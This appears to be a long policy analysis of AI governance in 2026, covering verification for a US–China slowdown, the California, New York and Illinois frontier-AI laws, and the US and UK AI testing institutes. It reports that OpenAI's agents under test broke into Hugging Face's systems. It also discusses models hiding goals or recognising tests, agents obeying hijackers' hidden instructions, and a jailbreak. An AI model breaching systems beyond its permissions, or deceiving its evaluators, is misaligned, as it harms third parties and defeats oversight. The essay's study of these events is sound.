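In 1963 the US, Britain and the Soviet Union reached a more encouraging agreement. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect explosions with its own instruments. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The US had started Project Vela, its test-detection program, in 1959, and it launched the first Vela satellites within two weeks of the treaty taking effect. Dafoe thinks any detailed plan for controlling AI written many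 years ahead is almost certain to fail. Verification hardware is a partial exception because it takes longer to build than a treaty takes to rewrite, so work on it has to start earlier.

### Buying time for alignment

Permanent prevention would substitute for alignment research, but most supporters of verification have a temporary slowdown in mind. The Center for Humane Technology's *All episodes* introduces an interview about verification with Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and the security researcher Janet Egan. The argument in the interview is that a coordinated slowdown would give alignment research and public institutions time to catch up.

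Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has also proposed a US–China slowdown. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s even under his plan. The plan requires data centres to keep running, so it depends on tools like Milton's. Governments would also still have to deal with most of the job losses.

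A temporary pause also depends on alignment research. To decide when to end it, the two governments would need tests that both accept as evidence that a model is safe. Without such tests, the pause would probably end when one side lost patience. Verification can show which model is running, but not what it is trying to do. If both countries froze development at a model that already had a hidden goal, both could pass every check while the model deceived its users.

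But once researchers had a safe model, the same tools could help with the adoption problem. A verifier that can identify a model's weights can confirm that a Chinese or American company is running the version that passed the safety tests. In the formula for the dispute, verification would then raise both d, the chance of preventing dangerous development, and a, the chance that developers adopt a solution. With the same starting values, adding 0.1 to both raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.092 for the optimist about alignment and 0.081 for the pessimist. Two people who disagree about how hard alignment is could therefore still agree to fund verification.

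The assumed increase of 0.1 may be too high, because verification changes nothing unless governments want a deal. Kyle Chan, now at Brookings, thinks Trump's confidence that the US is ahead makes him more willing to talk, but calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, the first users of verification tools may be regulators checking companies in their own country.

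## Laws on frontier AI developers before and after the July 2026 attack

The US has no national law on frontier AI developers, so the first regulators to check them will probably work for a state. California and New York adopted laws on such developers in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three laws derive from a California bill that failed.

### From a veto to three state laws

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, got SB 1047 through California's legislature. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes,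 and lawmakers made several, such as dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size and did not sufficiently account for whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which left out the audits and the shutdown requirement, and Newsom signed it. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the law requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. In a safety framework, a company describes how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

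State assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's RAISE Act. An earlier version also required outside audits. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), that requirement was removed during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

Illinois put the audits back with SB 315. Like the other two states' laws, it places its main duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

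| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, main duties 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deaths or injuries that make a catastrophe | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The laws cover misaligned AI as well as misuse. Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model has to contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

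From 2028 a company covered by the Illinois law has to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every year an outside auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain each failure and recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the attorney general. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

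### Who shaped the Illinois law

Most of SB 315 came from outside Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that it follows the same template as the California and New York laws. The audits also had a source within Illinois. In February 2025 Daniel Didech, a Democratic state representative, introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which would have required a published safety plan, a risk report every 90 days and a yearly outside audit. Didech later sponsored SB 315 in the House.

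A rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety plan and a transparency report. Another Didech bill would have added rules to protect children who use chatbots. Anthropic supported that stricter version, according to Capitol News Illinois, but its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, switched to SB 315, the negotiated compromise.

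Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The trade group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The House passed the bill unanimously and only five senators voted against it.

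OpenAI told the Senate's AI committee that it preferred a federal law but was open to states coordinating their rules. Schweikert writes in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois to help create a "de facto" national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a company that must obey all three states' laws has good reason to want those laws to match.

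Without Secure AI, Illinois would probably still have passed some version of the California law, since Didech already had a text and the two biggest developers were willing to accept it. If outside experts made a difference, it was most likely in the audit clause. Illinois kept its clause through negotiations and New York did not, though this may have been due to Didech's persistence or a weaker lobby.

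### What a disclosure law can do for alignment

None of these laws gives a developer a way to make a model pursue the right goals. They could help with the adoption problem.

Suppose researchers find a training method that stops models from deceiving their developers but adds a month to training. Published frameworks would show which companies had promised to use it, and an auditor could check whether they had kept the promise. If the method failed somewhere, the government could learn of it from an incident report and might warn everyone else. But a company that had never promised to use the method could skip it and still comply fully with the law.

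The fines are also small. Suppose skipping the extra month earns a company $20 million and the fine is $1 million. By the same reasoning that applies to cheating on a pause, skipping the month stays profitable unless an auditor would catch the company more than 95% of the time. If the law works, it will mostly be because the company fears how customers, employees and courts will respond to a bad audit report.

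In the earlier formula, a law that raised the chance of adoption from 0.6 to 0.65 would add 0.02 to the chance of a good outcome for the optimist about alignment and 0.002 for the pessimist. So someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless has little reason to value these laws as a way of getting a solution adopted. They might still value incident reports, because a government that knows how badly things are going is more likely to slow development.

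### What the attack exposed

The agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Illinois' governor had signed SB 315 on 6 July, so the attack can't have prompted that law. Only California's SB 53 was in force at the time, and it did not prevent the attack.

A faster reporting deadline would not have helped much either, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July, the day after it worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Most of the delay came before that, while OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. A rule requiring companies to watch their agents more closely would have been more useful.

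The attack also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and laws that apply only on release can miss such models. Illinois's SB 315 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a model, but the Illinois General Assembly text defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. The law covers a company's own use in other ways. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the safety framework must address the risks of internal use. Companies must also regularly send the state's emergency agency a summary of those risks (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). OpenAI would have had to tell Illinois what it thought its agents might do, though its assessment might have been wrong.

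### Inquiries, a voluntary accord and California's auditors

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the US House introduced two bills on frontier AI. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Later that month the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the disclosure did not prompt it.

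On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These promises resemble what Illinois will require, and they apply sooner. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no fine.

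California went further on 9 September, when Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors, SB 813 by Jerry McNerney and AB 1405 by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. From January 2029 anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law will have to register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an auditor can't review its own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair its judgement, and it must keep its reports for at least ten years. Auditors can also apply for a higher, voluntary status as an "independent verification organization".

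Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but one gives them an incentive to, because an audit can reduce their legal liability if their AI does harm. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that California was creating its own rules before national and international standards were ready.

Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside AI companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government could check.

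### Money and votes in November

The congressional elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The attack was only part of the reason. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) stresses anger about data centres, and 80,000 Hours guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the Democrats' win.

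Two rival donor groups also spent heavily on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won.

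The second group's better record means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. It put more than $4.1 million into a Senate race in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state, and its candidate lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First's choices were not a random sample either.

The careers of two lawmakers show how mixed the results were. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future also lost support because of his defeat. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given the group $25 million and planned to give as much again, but he dropped the second donation when OpenAI's employees protested.

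The elections made a federal law more likely, but it would still not be easy to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override him. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours doubts that tough rules have that much support.

### Can Washington override the states?

Much of the fight in Congress is over preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists other ways the Trump administration has since tried to preempt state laws.

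- In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws.

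EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this, and no court had settled the question by late November. Federal pressure can still affect state laws without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a law much like California's. A House committee approved it without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the Senate's majority leader, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

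Companies want one set of rules for the whole country. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

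The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would require risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In return, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the same areas. On 19 November Trahan proposed instead that federal law set a minimum and stricter state laws stay in force. Lau and colleagues cite a report that her new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published a new text.

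The other bill of 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who was hiring an AI specialist in October. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Yet the bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured tests. A staff member who understood how companies test AI could have caught this kind of mistake.

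### Did it help to have a bill ready?

July 2026 is a fair test of whether preparation pays off when a policy window opens, because governments differed in what they had ready.

| Place | What it had ready in July | Result by early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Two bills on auditors, with the legislature in session | Both became law in September |
| Congress | A draft from June | A bill within days, but no law |
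| Utah | A bill that had failed earlier in the year | Nothing yet, though Fiefia will try again |
| White House | No binding rules for developers | A voluntary accord |

This pattern fits the theory, since the only binding new laws here came from a legislature that already had bills pending, and the government with no rules to impose settled for promises. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan could introduce a detailed bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure because they had already published a draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the draft on 4 June, five weeks before the attack.

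This still doesn't show that preparation caused the results. California had bills ready because its politicians and voters already wanted to regulate AI, and the same politicians voted on the bills in September. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had introduced their bills in February 2025, so the legislature might have passed them even without the attack. Utah's legislature normally finishes its yearly session in March, so it could not have acted quickly even with a perfect bill ready. The White House had no rules ready because it opposed such rules.

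Newsom's executive order is better evidence that a policy window had opened. Nine days after signing two laws with deadlines years away, he decided that some of those deadlines were too slow. The ordinary progress of a bill doesn't easily explain that. Newsom could also act quickly because the laws already existed. He could not have brought forward the deadline for a register of auditors if no law had required one.

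The strongest evidence on the other side is that Congress had passed no law on frontier AI more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, despite having a draft, public concern and bipartisan sponsors. As 80,000 Hours recalls, it passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. A drafted bill is of little use when the two parties disagree about preemption and the president opposes strict rules. Wiblin thinks that slowing the race will take another shock at least as big as the July attack, and that people should work out their proposals before it comes. One of his favourite proposals is to bar companies from using a new model internally until it is six months old.

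Some preparation has started. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran helps lead. When an AI system malfunctions, they plan to call on contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress.

### Weak promises and missing auditors

The main weakness of the Illinois law is that the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a poor framework can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Wisor, who helped to shape the law, acknowledges this. The law may even reward vagueness, because a company that says it "may" consult outside experts complies whether or not it does, while one that promises a specific test has to run it. The NYU centre found such vague language in frameworks that companies have already published.

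Supporters reply that a weak law can lead to a stronger one. California required frameworks in 2025, Illinois added audits the next year, and California then set standards for auditors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from disclosure to verification. As the next step, Wisor wants outsiders to judge whether a model is ready for release. But weak rules can also prevent stronger ones. If Congress had adopted the original FRONTIER Act, the law could have blocked new state duties in these areas just as states were beginning to strengthen them.

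Company support for these laws also makes some people suspicious. OpenAI and Anthropic already published safety frameworks, so a law requiring them changes little for these companies but forces their competitors to catch up. 80,000 Hours accuses Anthropic of pushing a federal bill that would make it harder to stop dangerous training. But Anthropic backed the stricter Illinois bill with child protection rules, and much of the rest of the industry opposed SB 315. Support for a mild law is weak evidence of whether the companies would accept a rule that could delay a model.

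The audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so few start-ups would ever face it. Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of AI start-ups, nonetheless called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, according to Capitol News Illinois.

Kudon's point about timing was better. He told lawmakers that no American company is accredited to audit frontier models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but there are hardly any for frontier AI safety. An auditor could charge a large fee, complete a checklist and give the public false confidence.

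The NYU centre answers that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for people who can do the work. This is plausible, because few people will train for a profession that has no clients. The 2028 deadline leaves little time for an auditor who has to invent a method, but if AI develops fast enough to fit Christiano's timetable for an AI takeover, the first audit reports could come too late to matter.

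## The US and UK government AI institutes

Until there are qualified auditors, a government that wants to assess frontier models independently needs its own testers. In November 2023, the United States and Britain each founded an AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models and work out how to measure their dangers. Three years later, Mint's *AI oversight* calls the British institute the best-funded body of its kind in the world. The American institute has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its assessments.

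### How the two institutes began

President Biden's executive order on AI, which also advanced DNA screening, led to the American institute, part of NIST in the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* describes its early recruits, including Christiano and the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich. In April 2024 the department announced that the American and British institutes would work together.

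Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. By the end of 2024 it had 130 staff, 60 of them researchers, according to ZDNet Korea's *英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다…한국은?*. Most are civil servants, and they work with the defence and interior ministries on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). He also wanted it to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping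 AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that the center would now be the industry's main contact in government, with a smaller role for academics and civil society. The center continued to test companies' models, though this is awkward to combine with defending the same companies abroad.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order led to the centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which it had taken by mid-October. The name is confusing because nobody has built what researchers call superintelligence.

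### Six times the budget, or fifty

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. CAISI is also spending a $10 million loan from a fund for modernising government technology over two years, which gives it about $15 million a year. UK AISI's annual budget is about £66 million, or $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

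These figures explain why published comparisons differ so much. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times as much money ($89 million against $15 million). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says the American budget is about one-eighth of the British one, a comparison that leaves out the loan. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says Britain spends something like 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy. The American economy is nearly eight times as large as the British one, so a sixfold budget gap becomes roughly 48-fold after that adjustment.

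The ratio of six is the better guide to what the two institutes can do, because testing a model takes as many engineers and as much computing power in a large country as in a small one. The ratio of 50 compares the shares of national wealth that the two governments are willing to spend on the work. To match Britain by that measure, the US would have to spend about $700 million a year.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
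| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | About £66 million ($89 million) |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | 130 at the end of 2024 |
| Power to make developers cooperate | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Permanent head in November 2026 | None since July | Not comparable: an interim director took over in September 2025 |

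H.R. 9363, a bill from Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, would give CAISSI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he said nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer adds that a House rule prevented the committee from going above a $20 million ceiling. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money separately.

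A month later, Obernolte told Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that CAISI needed closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios agreed it could use more. He said the difficulty was recruitment, since people who can test frontier models can easily earn more at a company. He hopes to attract them for "tours of duty", much as the fellowships do.

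Britain is moving further ahead. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026 the government promised UK AISI another £120 million. The summer's incidents are a more likely influence on that decision than the serious flaws AI models found in PHP, a common programming language. Governments and companies took websites offline because of those flaws within two days of the announcement, and budgets take longer than that to prepare. The same package included £10 million a year to study how AI will affect jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about $13 million, more than Congress gives CAISI to test frontier AI.

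### What the testers found

Testing before release depends on the developer's cooperation. The developer gives the institute access to a new model, sometimes with some safeguards switched off. The testers measure what the model can do and look for ways to make it break its rules. They report their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix.

In September 2025, OpenAI described how both institutes had tested its products. UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed the product and retrained some of its classifiers in response. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use a computer for its user. Testers who combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of the session about half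 the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The American team did this on a budget of $10 million and without the power to order a repair. OpenAI had its own reasons to act, because customers would not want strangers controlling their accounts. Advisers without authority have the best chance of getting a flaw fixed when the repair takes little work and leaving the flaw open would embarrass the company. If the testers had instead recommended delaying the product by six months, OpenAI could have released it on schedule anyway.

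Both institutes found flaws that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI might later have found some of them itself, or an outside security researcher might have reported them after release. Even so, this is better evidence of a counterfactual effect than most of the policy work considered so far offers, because it includes a specific flaw, a date and a fix.

The institutes have also published tools and test results for others to use. UK AISI released Inspect, a free software toolkit for testing models, in 2024. Later that year the two institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey an attacker's hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models.

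By mid-2026 the British institute seemed to be doing better than the American one. Transformer notes that OpenAI's public report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, but none from CAISSI. UK AISI's larger budget and staff probably explain some of the difference. The reports may exaggerate it, though, because they would leave out anything CAISSI found in classified work. Transformer also gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which supports AI safety work and has an interest in stronger institutes.

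Most of these findings concern misuse or ordinary security. Testing for misalignment is harder, because the testers want to know what a model would do when nobody is checking. UK AISI and the research group Apollo Research helped Anthropic test Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before its release in September 2025. The model sometimes said it thought it was being tested, which is the problem Christiano warns about. A larger budget would pay for more tests, but researchers would still have to find tests that a model can't recognise.

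### The June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

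The US government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon had given the administration a report about one, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) says other companies had also warned the government. Anthropic said the concern involved getting Fable to help with cybersecurity tasks such as finding flaws in software. It described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence.

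The Commerce Department already employed people with the technical skills to judge whether the problem was narrow. They could have measured how often the jailbreak worked and whether it let an attacker do anything that other available models would not. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that somebody briefed CAISI's head, Chris Fall, on what the model could do. But these tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

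CAISSI was more involved afterwards. On the Monday after the order, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to restore access, and on 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to some "trusted" American organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Engadget reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. CAISSI's testers may have done some of that analysis, but Lutnick did not give the results.

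CAISI therefore had at most a small part in starting the ban and possibly a larger one in ending it. This account relies heavily on anonymous officials, who often exaggerate the importance of their own side. Fall's briefing may have persuaded someone that the danger was real. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the ban was a sensible precaution or an expensive mistake.

The ban showed that the US government can take a frontier model off the market overnight without a new law. That matters to people who want governments to be able to slow AI down. But the power belonged to export-control officials, and it was poorly suited to dealing with misaligned AI. An order about foreign nationals doesn't stop a company's American staff from running a dangerous model internally or training the next one.

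It also showed how companies respond when they can't see the reasons for a decision. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". With a published test and threshold, he would at least have known what the model had to pass.

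### Removed directors and unpublished reports

The trouble at CAISI began before the ban. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to lead it, and the White House removed him four days later. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Putting someone in charge of testing a former employer is a legitimate concern, but the government could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. Most of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them, so an agency that rules them out will struggle to hire anyone as good.

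Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned after about three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reports that the government confirmed his resignation on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the next day. The head of NIST has since run CAISSI as acting director.

In June, between these two departures, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order on testing. White House officials had also made CAISSI take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. As of 8 November, CAISSI still wasn't publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

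The new order moved much of the authority to the intelligence agencies. It asks developers to voluntarily let the government see certain models up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, check the standards while the agencies keep the final decision.

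It makes sense to keep some results secret, since a full account of how testers got a model to attack a power grid would help people who want to attack one. But CAISI could publish its overall judgement of a model and keep the method classified, whereas the halt covered its assessments entirely.

### How close to the White House?

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move would fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had informally asked CAISI staff to report to one of its offices.

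Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Supporters think the move could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June suggest the supporters are partly right, because CAISSI had the relevant expertise but was too far removed from the people making the decision. But its staff had also seen the White House remove a director after four days, so a tester who reports to the same White House has reason to hesitate before writing that a favoured company's model is unsafe.

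UK AISI also has close ties to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. According to Transformer, these ties help the institute influence regulation and work with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer doesn't name a rule that changed as a result, so the evidence that UK AISI influences government is weaker than the evidence that it helps developers fix flaws.

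An institute close to the government can therefore still speak openly. British ministers may also find it easier not to interfere with their testers, because most of the models being tested come from American companies. A bad result for OpenAI doesn't threaten Britain's biggest employer or a minister's promise of national leadership in AI.

But relying on foreign companies is risky. As worded, the June order barred all foreign nationals, including British government testers, from Anthropic's models. If the US government did this again during a real emergency, the institute with the most money and staff could lose access when its findings mattered most. The two institutes' agreement to share research would help only if CAISI had the people to do the tests and permission to pass on the results.

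Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder for a later president to abolish by defining its duties in law. It also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and long experience with national security work. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have had CAISI license the private auditors of AI companies. CAISI would still need explicit protection for its reports, and probably for its director, to guarantee that it could publish a finding the president disliked.

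### Do government tests give false assurance?

Some people worry that weak government testing is worse than none. If officials have tested a model, customers and politicians may assume it is safe, even though the testers had two weeks, saw only what the company chose to show them and could not have stopped the release.

The tests may also miss dangerous behavior. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result. An agent that books the right flight passes, even if it made a serious mistake along the way. It might also pass if it broke into the airline's computers to get the booking. There is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world.

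False assurance can do harm if it makes a developer less careful. In a hypothetical case, 20% of new models have a serious flaw and the developer's own testers catch half of them, so 10% of models still have a flaw at release. A government institute that catches 30% of the remaining flaws lowers this to 7%. But if the developer relies on the institute and catches only a quarter of the flaws itself, the figure rises to 10.5%, slightly worse than with no institute.

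Whether developers behave like this is an open question. Companies have commercial reasons to keep testing, and they would still get the blame for a disaster. But they also face pressure to release quickly, and a favourable government report could give executives an argument for ending tests early.

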